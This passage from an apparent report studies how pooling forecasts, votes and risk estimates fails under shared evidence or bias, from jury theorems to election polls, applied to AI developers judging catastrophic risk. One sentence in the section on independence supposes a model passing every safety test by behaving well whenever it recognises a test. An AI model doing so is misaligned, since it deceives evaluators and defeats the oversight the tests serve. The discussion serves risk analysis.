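Prelec and colleagues proved a similar result. Votes and confidence levels alone cannot identify the right answer, even with infinitely many ideal respondents. In their example, two questions get identical responses: two-thirds of people say yes with a confidence of two-thirds, and one-third say no with a confidence of five-sixths. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only respondents' predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions. Under the assumptions of the example, respondents predict an average yes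 vote of 81% on the first question and 42% on the second, so the actual 67% is lower than predicted on the first and higher than predicted on the second.

The experiments covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

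The art prices are the closest parallel to a shared bias. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so most people guess low about unfamiliar ones, and a vote counts that common knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, for a verdict of "expensive".

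### Correcting for shared information

For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed a related method called pivoting. Each judge gives an estimate and also predicts the average of the other judges' estimates. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, subtracts the average prediction from the average estimate and adds the difference to the average estimate.

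Suppose the true risk is 5%, and all the developers have read a published report that puts it at 1%. Each also has private test results, which are noisy but centred on 5%. The developers weight the report and their own tests equally, so in a large group their estimates average −3.77 in log-odds, or 2.3%. When they predict what the others will say, they know that the others have read the report, but their best guess about the others' private tests is their own estimate. The average prediction is therefore halfway between the report's −4.60 and the average estimate of −3.77, which is 1.5%.

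The developers' own estimates are higher than the estimates they expect from one another, which shows that the report is pulling the group down. The minimal pivot adds this gap once and gives 3.4%, while adding it twice gives exactly 5% in this example. In general, if judges give their private evidence a weight *w*, the average of a large group's estimates misses the truth by 1/*w* times the gap.

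But *w* is usually unknown. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding the gap twice as a standard rule, and proves that within this model, for large crowds, two is the largest multiple that never does worse than the simple average. In data from twelve experiments, the minimal pivot reduced the typical error by between 1% and 29%, and Rilling's version by between 1% and 30%. Both did best on an experiment with biased coins, where the researchers controlled which flips everyone saw and which were private, and worst on one of the two sets of predictions about college basketball games.

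Pivoting only works if the private evidence is unbiased, which Palley and Soll's model assumes. Suppose the developers' own tests understate the risk by one unit, so that they centre on 1.9%. The estimates now average 1.4% and the predictions 1.2%. Adding the gap twice removes the influence of the published report and gives 1.9%, which still contains all of the tests' bias.

If the developers all read their evidence too hopefully, rather than relying on a misleading report, there may be no gap between their estimates and their predictions of one another's estimates. A company that doesn't realise it is optimistic has no reason to expect competent colleagues with similar evidence to be either more or less worried than it is. In that case the estimates and the predictions both average 1.9%, and the correction is zero. The developers would give the same answers to both questions if the true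 risk really were 1.9%. The second question helps only with distortions that the developers can recognise in one another, such as reliance on the same report.

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, proved that in a large population, people's beliefs and their predictions of the average belief can together identify the truth, even if people are somewhat wrong about what others think. The proof requires that each person interpret their own evidence correctly and that most people's evidence be nearly independent once the truth is fixed. They note that independence would be hard to defend if, for example, people all got their political information from the same few noisy news sources. AI developers who rely on the same published tests are in much the same position.

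### How these methods do on real forecasts

A method that works for state capitals may not work for future events, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross et al., 2020) tested this in three preregistered studies of football games, elections and basketball games. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

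| Who predicted what | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Students with the best scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Online workers, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Online workers with the best scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

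The method beat a majority vote by one to three percentage points among people who knew the subject, but it could reduce accuracy among people who only thought they did. With online workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it got 71.8% of the races right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. FiveThirtyEight did better in every row, and its election forecasts used polls, which are evidence from outside the group.

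The theory behind the surprisingly popular method also assumes a very large group, and there are only a few developers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four independent AI models that answered two-choice questions with accuracies from 60% to 90%. They estimated each model's predictions of the others' answers from how often the models agreed. The surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. The simulated models shared no bias, so adjusting for one only lost information.

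*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) proposes another correction for shared information. It compares the share of estimates above the group average with the share of predictions above it, and uses the result to choose a different point in the ranking of estimates. The method works best in moderate to large groups whose members disagree strongly. Its answer is always one of the original estimates, so if all of them are too low, the answer will be too low as well.

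Catastrophic risks also have probabilities near 0, where pivoting has worked less well. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, the minimal pivot helped most when the chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. Participants' answers leaned towards 50%, and Palley and Soll thought this was because some participants expected coins to be fair. The model did not include that expectation, so the formula did not fully correct for it.

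### Correcting from a record of past errors

The five friends in the driving example could correct a standing bias by adding their average past shortfall to their next guess. The five developers can do the same if they pooled their estimates on *m* earlier questions of the same kind and the right answers are now known. With a correlation of 0.5, an optimism of one unit and noise that is independent across questions, this correction reduces the mean squared error from 1.6 to 0.6 + 0.6/*m*.

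Correcting for the bias with one past question reduces the error to 1.2, which is lower than the 1.5 that an unlimited number of developers would reach without a record. With ten past questions, the error falls to 0.66. If the developers were unbiased, however, a correction based on one past question would double the error from 0.6 to 1.2. The correction helps on average only if the squared bias is larger than 0.6/*m*, where *m* is the number of past questions.

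Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. If the errors had been noise around the true cost, overestimates and underestimates would have roughly balanced. The researchers concluded that honest error could not explain the pattern and that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, meaning that estimators deliberately understated costs.

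A planner who trusts this record can multiply the next rail estimate by about 1.45. This corrects for the average error but not for the large differences between projects, so a single corrected estimate may still be far off.

The British government adopted a correction of this kind in the early 2000s. HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, introduced "for the first time" an explicit adjustment for the "systematic optimism" of past appraisals. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* based the size of the adjustment on a study of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The guidance recommended adding between 2% and 24% to the estimated capital cost of standard buildings, and between 6% and 66% for non-standard civil engineering.

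These ranges are wide because the bias differs between kinds of project. It also differs between countries. Odeck (2004) found that 620 Norwegian road projects overran by about 8% on average, well under half the figure for roads in the international sample. A correction based on the wrong set of past projects could be several times too large or too small. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* page therefore tells appraisers to use better data where they have it and to adjust for the particular project.

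Estimators can also change their estimates in response to a correction. Suppose a project will cost £100 million, its sponsor reports £60 million, and officials add 66%, which gives almost exactly the right figure. If the sponsor learns about the rule and reports £50 million next time, the corrected figure is only £83 million. This is a serious possibility if Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right about deliberate misrepresentation, because a sponsor who understates a cost to win approval has the same reason to understate it further.

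The Treasury's 2026 guide, *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, still has chapters on adjusting for optimism bias. This suggests that officials find the adjustment usable, but it is weak evidence that it works. A proper test would check whether adjusted estimates match final costs on average. A fall in overruns would not be enough, because a larger budget reduces the measured overrun even if the project costs no less, and could encourage more spending.

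Developers would have to build such a record from events less serious than a catastrophe. Suppose they had put the risk at 1.9% for each of 200 separate events. About four of the events would happen if they were right, and about ten if the true risk was 5%. That difference could reveal a one-unit optimism, but they might be more or less optimistic about catastrophe.

### Comparing estimators with different stakes

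Another approach is to ask people who do not gain if the project goes ahead. Suppose AI developers put a risk at 1.9% on average, and a large group of outside assessors with the same evidence puts it at 5%. The two estimates differ by one unit in log-odds. If each group's noise has averaged out, that gap is the difference between their biases. The developers may be too optimistic by one unit and the outsiders unbiased, or the developers may be right and the outsiders too pessimistic. Both groups may also be too optimistic, the developers by two units and the outsiders by one, in which case the true risk is 12.5%.

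If the developers gain from a low estimate and the outsiders from a high one, and each group's bias favors its interests, then the true risk lies between the developers' 1.9% and the outsiders' 5%. Averaging the two estimates in log-odds gives 3.1%, which is correct only if the biases are equal and opposite. An analyst who doesn't know how large the biases are can justify the range but not the midpoint.

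The comparison also has to separate the effect of having a stake in the estimate from other differences between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders may know less about a company's unreleased model, or may have become outsiders because they were already worried about AI. An ideal experiment would give everyone the same evidence and decide by lottery who gains from a low estimate. Credit ratings come closer to this than most real cases, because some agencies charge the issuer of a bond, others charge investors, and both kinds may rate the same bond.

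If stakes vary in size, an analyst can extrapolate to what people with no stake would estimate. Suppose people with a full financial stake in a developer estimate the risk at 1.9%, and otherwise similar people with half that stake estimate it at 3.1%. Halving the stake raised the estimate by half a unit of log-odds, so if the effect is proportional to the stake, people with no stake would say 5%. This corrects only for the optimism that comes from money. Any optimism people would have without a stake, for instance because they trained in the same field or trust the same safety tests, would remain, and the 5% would be too low by that amount.

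## Juries whose members share evidence or a bias

Many decisions about AI models are yes-or-no decisions. Instead of collecting risk estimates, a regulator might ask five developers whether it is safe to proceed and follow the majority. Mathematicians and philosophers have studied such votes since the eighteenth century, mostly with juries in mind, but their results apply to any yes-or-no question with a correct answer. The results depend on each voter's competence, which is the probability that the voter picks the correct answer.

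### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two assumptions. All voters have the same competence, which is above one half, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. (The theorem considers only groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

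Suppose five voters each have a competence of 0.68. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.68³ × 0.32², or 32%. The chance that exactly four are right is 34%, and the chance that all five are right is 15%. The majority is therefore right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for any one member. A majority of 11 such voters would be right 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In a very large group, the share of voters who are right settles near 68%, well above the half needed for a majority.

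By the same arithmetic, if every voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows, as List (2002) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Owen, Grofman and Feld, in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*, extended this to voters of unequal competence whose average is below one half. Small groups can be exceptions. In one of their examples, three voters have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two others are always wrong. The average is only 0.48, but the majority is right whenever the first three voters all are, which happens 50.4% of the time.

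If voters are independent and equally competent, as Condorcet assumed, the reliability of a verdict depends only on the absolute margin of votes. List compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. Under these assumptions, the second verdict is more reliable, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Most people would probably trust the first more, and they have some reason to, because such a close split in a large jury would suggest that the assumptions were wrong. A thousand independent voters who were each right with probability 0.68 would cast about 680 correct votes, give or take 15.

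### When everyone sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. The jurors can't think of any other way the hair could have got there, so they convict. Adding jurors would not help, because the new jurors would see the same misleading evidence.

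In Dietrich and List's model, the jurors share one body of evidence, which depends on the truth, and each independently interprets it and votes accordingly. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal interpreter would reach, but even an ideal interpreter goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, its majority verdict converges on the ideal interpreter's. The chance of a correct verdict therefore rises toward, but not above, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

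Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in five, and voters are right 80% of the time when it is good and 20% of the time when it misleads. Each voter's overall competence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is 0.68 again. The votes are now correlated, because the quality of the evidence affects every voter at once. The covariance between two votes is the variance in competence between the two cases, 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6², or 0.058. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, 0.68 × 0.32, gives a correlation of 0.26.

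| Voters | Correct majority, independent votes | Correct majority, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |
| 11 | 90% | 79% |
| 25 | 97% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Five voters already gain most of the accuracy they can get from voting, although the difference looks small with so few. Better evidence would help more than extra voters. If the evidence were misleading one time in ten instead of one time in five, five voters would be right 85% of the time, which no number of voters could achieve with the original evidence.

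The difference is much larger when a regulator treats a unanimous vote as proof of safety. Suppose the regulator starts with a 5% chance that the step is dangerous, and all five developers vote "safe". If their votes were independent, the odds of safety would rise by a factor of (0.68/0.32)⁵, or 43, and the chance of danger would fall to 0.12%. If they have all read the same evidence, the odds rise by a factor of just under 4, and the chance of danger falls only to 1.3%. Further "safe" votes would barely change that figure. The version that Dietrich and List published in 2004 shows that, in criminal trials, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, a regulator who insisted on a chance of danger below 1% could never approve this step on this evidence, however many developers voted for it.

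Correlation between votes doesn't always make a group's verdict less reliable. Suppose each of five developers runs one independent test that gives the right answer 68% of the time. If they each vote according to their own test, the majority is right 81% of the time. If they share their results before voting and each follows the majority of the tests, all five votes are identical, and each is right 81% of the time. Sharing raises the correlation from 0 to 1 and leaves the group's verdict as reliable as before, but a regulator who has seen one vote now learns nothing more from the other four.

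### Why independence is hard to defend, and a theorem that does without it

A secret ballot prevents copying, but a common cause can still make votes correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) give an example in *Independent Opinions?*. If sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant, then one juror's "innocent" vote is evidence that the day is sunny, and so that other jurors will vote "innocent" too.

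The usual way to deal with a common cause is to hold it fixed. Among trials on sunny days with the same witnesses and the same fingerprints, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent. But within such a narrow class, Condorcet's other assumption, that each juror is right more often than not, can fail. In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Jurors faced with that evidence will nearly always be wrong. Condorcet's theorem needs both assumptions to hold for the same class of problem, but independence is believable only for narrow classes and competence above one half only for broad ones.

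Developers' risk estimates can share an error even if each developer runs its own tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of several doctors who each test the same patient for a virus. Something about the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable. Likewise, if five companies each designed their own safety tests for a model, the model could pass all five sets by behaving well whenever it recognised a test.

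Dietrich and Spiekermann's repair, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), still assumes that votes are independent on each particular problem but weakens the assumption about competence. They assume only that voters "tend to competence", meaning that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common across problems as 0.4, 0.8 is at least as common as 0.2, and so on for every such pair. They conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". As a group grows, its probability of being right approaches the share of problems on which voters are more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are as likely right as wrong. If voters are more likely right on 70% of problems, more likely wrong on 20% and equally likely to be either on 10%, a huge group will be right 75% of the time.

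The earlier example meets this condition, since a competence of 0.8 is four times as common as 0.2. When the condition fails, voting can reduce accuracy even if voters are right more often than not. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.95 on 45% of problems and 0.4 on the other 55%. A single voter is right 65% of the time, five voters are right 62% of the time, and an unlimited number are right only 45% of the time. Voting helps little on the easy problems, where a single voter is already nearly always right, but on the hard ones each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

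Developers could easily meet the condition and still be poor judges of danger. Suppose 95% of proposed steps are safe, and each developer votes "safe" 90% of the time whether the step is safe or not. Each developer is then correct 86% of the time. A majority of five is correct 94% of the time, because it approves almost everything and most steps are safe. But the majority objects to fewer than one dangerous step in a hundred, while a single developer objects to one in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related problem, which it calls incredible truths. People can be reliable in general and still nearly always fail to recognise a truth that seemed very unlikely beforehand, and catastrophe from the next model would be such a truth.

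### How much correlation a majority can withstand

Some results show that Condorcet's conclusion still holds when votes are correlated, if the correlation is limited. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports that Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, provided the average covariance between voters is small enough. Some pairs of voters may be strongly correlated, as long as most pairs are not.

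Cantelli's inequality guarantees that a majority vote does at least as well as one voter if the average correlation is small enough and there are enough voters. If a group's share of correct votes has mean *p* and variance *v*, the chance that correct votes are not a majority is at most *v*/(*v* + (*p* − ½)²). With a competence of 0.68, the guarantee holds only if *v* is below 0.015. An unlimited number of voters would meet that limit if their average correlation were below 0.07. Meeting it with independent voters would take at least fifteen, so five developers can't rely on this guarantee even if their votes are independent. They may still gain from voting, as the table showed, but the average correlation alone doesn't determine whether they do. The voters who got worse by voting had a correlation of 0.33, not much higher than the 0.26 of those who improved.

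Pivato generalised Ladha's result to many pooling rules, including averages, medians and votes among more than two options. The theorem requires that each voter's expected vote, given the truth, point to the correct answer, and that individual votes not be too erratic. It also requires the average covariance between voters' errors to shrink to zero as the group grows, which can happen in a large society where people's errors are correlated mainly with those of people they know. If each of 1,000 voters has a correlation of 0.5 with ten others and none with the rest, the average correlation is only 0.005. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, these voters are equivalent to 167 independent ones.

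Five developers with the same correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.67 independent ones, because in such a small group every developer's errors are correlated with every other's. Pivato's theorem is about groups that grow without limit, so it does not apply to five developers. Even with more developers, the average covariance would not shrink as the theorem requires if the newcomers read the same research and used the same tests. A large enough shared bias would also violate the theorem's requirement about expected votes, however weak the correlation.

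One company may also have an outsized influence on the rest. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a result by Boland and colleagues in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. As the group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the chance that a voter judging alone is right. For *p* = 0.68, the limit is 26%. Suppose each voter copies the leader 40% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.6 × 0.68, or 41%, of the others are right, so the majority is wrong too. A huge group is then right 68% of the time, as often as its leader. This could easily happen if most developers looked to the same respected laboratory for a view on whether a new kind of model was safe.

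Another approach is to change the number of votes required for a verdict. In *Optimal jury design for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011) studied juries of *n* members who are equally correlated and each correct with probability *p*. They found a quota at which the chance of a correct verdict does not depend on the correlation. Positive correlation lowers that chance under any smaller quota and raises it under any larger one. If votes depend on one another only in pairs, this quota is 1 + (*n* − 1)*p* correct votes.

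For five voters with a competence of 0.75, the quota is exactly four. Four or more will be right 63% of the time, whatever the correlation. That is worse than one voter alone (75%) or a majority of five independent voters (90%). With a competence of 0.68, the quota is 3.72, and no rule can require a fraction of a vote. Developers would also need to know their competence to calculate the quota, and they would need to be equally competent and equally correlated. Real companies are unlikely to meet any of these conditions, so the quota is more useful for understanding voting rules than for choosing one.

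Kaniovski and Zaigraev also found that a unanimity rule always leaves the jury less competent than one juror, because a correct unanimous verdict requires that juror and all the others to be right. But this result counts a failure to agree as an error, which may not suit a decision about a dangerous step. If unanimity is required only for going ahead, disagreement leaves things as they are.

In the common-evidence example, one developer would wrongly approve a dangerous step 32% of the time, but all five would do so only 6.6% of the time. Correlation weakens this protection considerably, since five independent developers would all wrongly approve the step only 0.3% of the time. Requiring all five to approve would also block more safe steps, because all five would approve a safe step only 26% of the time, compared with 68% for one developer.

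### When pooling makes the wrong decision more likely

A shared bias pushes voters' estimates in the same direction every time, whereas common evidence sometimes misleads them and sometimes helps them. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, five agents judge an initiative with a true value of −1. Their individual errors have a variance of 1, but now a shared bias also adds 1.5 to every estimate. Their estimates centre on +0.5, so a typical agent thinks the initiative is worthwhile. The table shows how often they would wrongly go ahead.

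| Who decides | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One given developer | 69% | 69% |
| Any one of the five can act | 99.7% | 94% |
| Majority of the five | 83% | 73% |
| Average of the five estimates | 87% | 74% |
| All five must agree | 16% | 35% |

A vote or an average still beats letting any one of the five go ahead on its own, but both are worse than leaving the decision to a single developer. A single developer decides against going ahead 31% of the time, because its own pessimistic error is large enough to offset the shared optimism. Pooling cancels pessimistic errors along with optimistic ones, and it does so more completely when the developers are more independent, so correlation reduces the damage here. With unlimited developers, the average would wrongly favour going ahead 76% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and always if their errors were independent.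 Averaging still reduces the squared error, but it makes the estimate more likely to fall on the wrong side of zero.

The general condition follows from the error formula. Let *d* be the distance between the truth and the point at which the decision changes, and let *b* be the size of a shared bias that pushes estimates towards that point. With normal errors, the average of *n* estimates leads to the wrong decision with probability

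Φ((*b* − *d*)/*s*), where *s* = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pooling more estimates makes *s* smaller, as long as ρ is below 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, this lowers the chance of a wrong decision. If *b* equals *d*, the chance stays at 50%. If *b* is larger than *d*, the chance rises. In other words, pooling makes the wrong decision more likely whenever the bias is large enough to put the typical estimate on the wrong side of the line. For these developers, the same condition determines whether a majority vote helps or harms.

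Averaging therefore does harm when the true risk is only slightly above the limit. Suppose a rule permits training if the estimated risk is below 4%, and developers underestimate every risk by one unit of log-odds, with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the true risk is 5%, one developer's estimate would wrongly permit training 78% of the time, and the average of five would do so 84% of the time. If the true risk is 20%, those figures fall to 21% for one developer and 15% for the average. To avoid wrongful approvals, a regulator would do better to ask one developer at random if the true risk is between 4% and about 10%, and to average all five if it is higher. But the regulator can't tell from the estimates which case applies, because nobody knows the true risk beforehand.

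Requiring all five to agree is the only group rule in the table that does better than a single developer. Like relying on the highest risk estimate, it partly offsets the optimism, but how often it blocks worthwhile initiatives depends on whether developers really are optimistic. If the errors are independent and an initiative is actually worth +1, five developers with an optimism of 1.5 would all agree to it 97% of the time, but five unbiased developers would do so only 42% of the time. A regulator who suspects strong optimism therefore has a good reason to require unanimity, while one who thinks developers are unbiased should expect the rule to mostly block useful work.

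### Voters who know they are more eager than the regulator

These calculations assume that developers vote for what they believe. But developers might understand the risk correctly and still be willing to accept more of it than the public would. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, asked what rule a decision maker should use when all the voters share a preference for going ahead, meaning that they need less proof than the decision maker does to favour it.

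In one of Kattwinkel and Winter's examples, nine voters each receive a private signal, which is favourable two times in three if going ahead is right and one time in three if it is wrong. The voters want to go ahead if at least three signals are favourable, but the decision maker wants at least five. Requiring five votes in favour does not resolve this conflict. If the others vote according to their signals, the vote of someone with an unfavourable signal matters only when exactly four others vote in favour. Four favourable signals are enough for that voter, who therefore votes in favour too. Everyone with an unfavourable signal can reason the same way, so the votes stop being informative. Kattwinkel and Winter proved that no rule can give the decision maker the ideal result when such a conflict exists.

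The best available rule approves the proposal only if the number of votes in favour is neither too low nor too high. Kattwinkel and Winter compare it to a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a death penalty case if the judges unanimously found the defendant guilty. The upper limit gives voters a reason to be honest. If eight of nine voters have favourable signals, an honest vote from the ninth leaves the count at eight, while a dishonest yes brings it to nine and may get the proposal rejected. When the decision maker is much harder to convince than the voters, any optimal rule that responds to the votes at all must have such an upper limit.

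The upper limit is there to create an incentive. In this model, nine favourable signals are still better evidence than eight, so a regulator would have to promise to reject some proposals with the strongest support, and keep that promise after seeing the votes. The rule also relies on voters having independent signals and knowing what those signals mean. It gives developers a reason to reveal any doubts they have, but it can't help if shared optimism has kept them from having doubts.

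## Election polls that missed in the same direction

The five-developer example used an invented error correlation of 0.5. Researchers can measure the correlation for election polls, because many firms estimate the same result in the same few weeks and the vote count soon shows the actual result.

### Splitting the error of 4,221 polls

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The comparison used the Republican's share of the two-party vote. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, when few voters are still changing their minds.

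A pollster who interviews 800 people usually reports a margin of error of ±3.5 points, which is supposed to cover the result 95% of the time. That implies a typical error of about 1.8 points, but the typical error was actually 3.5 points. Intervals based on random sampling alone contained the result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

The excess could have come from firms scattering more widely around the truth, or from all the polls of a race missing together. To separate the two, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled the result of poll *i* in election *r* as a normal draw around a share *p*_i, where

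log-odds of *p*_i = log-odds of *v*_r + α_r + β_r*t*_i

variance = *p*_i(1 − *p*_i)/*n*_i + τ_r²

Here *v*_r is the Republican's actual share, *n*_i is the number of respondents and *t*_i is the time left before the election. α_r is the election-day error common to every poll of the election, and β_r lets that error change over the final weeks. The first part of the variance is random sampling error, and τ_r² is extra scatter, for instance from differences in method. Many races have too few polls to estimate their own α_r precisely, so the model also uses the size of the common errors in other races. When the researchers ran the model on simulated polls with no common error, it gave an estimate of 0.2 points, so the method itself adds very little to the common error it estimates.

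In the real data, the average size of the common error, regardless of which party it favoured, was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. The standard deviation of the polls around that error was 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 points respectively. The split between common error and scatter is partly a modelling choice, because this model counts a firm's consistent lean towards one party as scatter.

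The paper calls the polls' shared error a bias, but in this report's terms it is mostly correlated noise. Across all the elections, the polls' errors centred on roughly zero, so the shared error favoured Republicans in some races and Democrats in others.

### What another poll adds

These figures can be used to calculate how much each extra poll improves an average. If the common errors are normally distributed, their average size of 2.1 points implies a standard deviation of 2.6. Combined with the scatter of 2.8, that gives a single Senate poll a typical error of 3.8 points, close to the 3.7 in the data. The table applies the error formula to larger numbers of polls, and its last column shows the error for independent random samples.

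| Polls averaged | Senate | Governor | President | Independent random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

The implied error correlation for Senate polls is 0.47, so an average of Senate polls, however many it includes, is no more accurate than an average of about 2.1 independent polls. The limit is 1.9 for governor polls and 3.1 for presidential polls. Five Senate polls provide three-quarters of the improvement that averaging can bring, and the average Senate race in the data had about seven. Going from five polls to twenty reduces the error by only 0.2 points, whereas an analyst who treated the polls as independent random samples would expect the error to halve.

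### Where the common error comes from

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several sources of shared error. Firms have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and more than 90% of those they contact for election surveys don't respond. If supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer, as some earlier research found, every firm that fails to correct for this will miss in the same direction. Firms also use similar questions to decide who is likely to vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all. Some respondents may also misreport their intentions. Another poll that uses the usual methods would have the same problems.

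Polling errors were also correlated between races. When polls in a state were too favourable to one party's candidate for governor, they tended to be too favourable to its Senate candidate too, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation between errors in presidential and Senate polls was 0.50.

Pollsters can also make their errors more alike by adjusting their results towards those of other firms, which is known as herding. Suppose five firms with independent errors publish one after another, and each after the first reports the midpoint between its own result and the average of the polls already out. The first poll's result gets 49% of the weight in the final average, and the five polls together are worth only 3.2 independent polls. Because they also agree more closely than unadjusted polls would, herding makes the average look more reliable even though it makes it less reliable.

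Many people suspected pollsters of herding in 2024. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, examined that year's polls in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). It measured errors on the margin between the two candidates, which changes by two points when one point of vote share moves from one candidate to the other. In the presidential battleground states, polls of the same race had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020. Simple random samples of 800 people would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

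To test for herding, the task force compared each poll with other firms' polls from the week before its release and the week after. If a firm copies, its results should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones. Only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls. The polls more likely agreed because more firms had begun to weight their samples by party or past vote, which pulls different samples towards the same totals. When the task force applied common weights to pollsters' raw data, the results moved closer together without any copying. Pasek and colleagues warn that similar methods can still "amplify shared blind spots".

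The same exercise shows that weighting can reduce a shared error. The raw responses overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographic groups reduced the error to 5.5 points. In the samples that had recorded 2020 vote, weighting by that as well reduced it to 3.4 points. Weighting can do this because it uses facts from outside the polls, such as the result of the last election.

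### The misses of 2020, 2024 and 2026

*Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years* (2021) reports that polls from the last two weeks overstated Joe Biden by 3.9 points. The last larger miss was in 1980, when polls overstated Jimmy Carter by 6 points. Campbell reports that the 2020 polls underestimated Donald Trump regardless of their method or how close to the election they were taken. Averaging polls that used different methods would therefore not have corrected the error. The association's task force on 2020 could not establish the cause, but it concluded that the pattern was "consistent with systemic non-response", as quoted in an article from the Center for Politics.

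The 2024 polls were more accurate than those in 2020 but again overstated support for Democrats. Pasek and colleagues found that 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the campaign missed the margin by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020. On average, they overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020.

Their figures for national presidential polls also show how much pooling helped. The first column below is the average miss of a single poll, and the second is the miss of all the polls averaged together. A plus sign means the polls overstated the Democrat.

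| Election | Average miss of one poll | Miss of the average of all polls |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 |

In 2008, the polls missed on both sides, and averaging them removed nearly all of the error. In 2024, averaging 60 polls by 36 firms reduced the error only from 2.6 points to 2.5. Over the seven elections, averaging reduced the mean error from 2.9 points to 2.1. Nobody could tell before an election whether the polls would miss on both sides or in the same direction.

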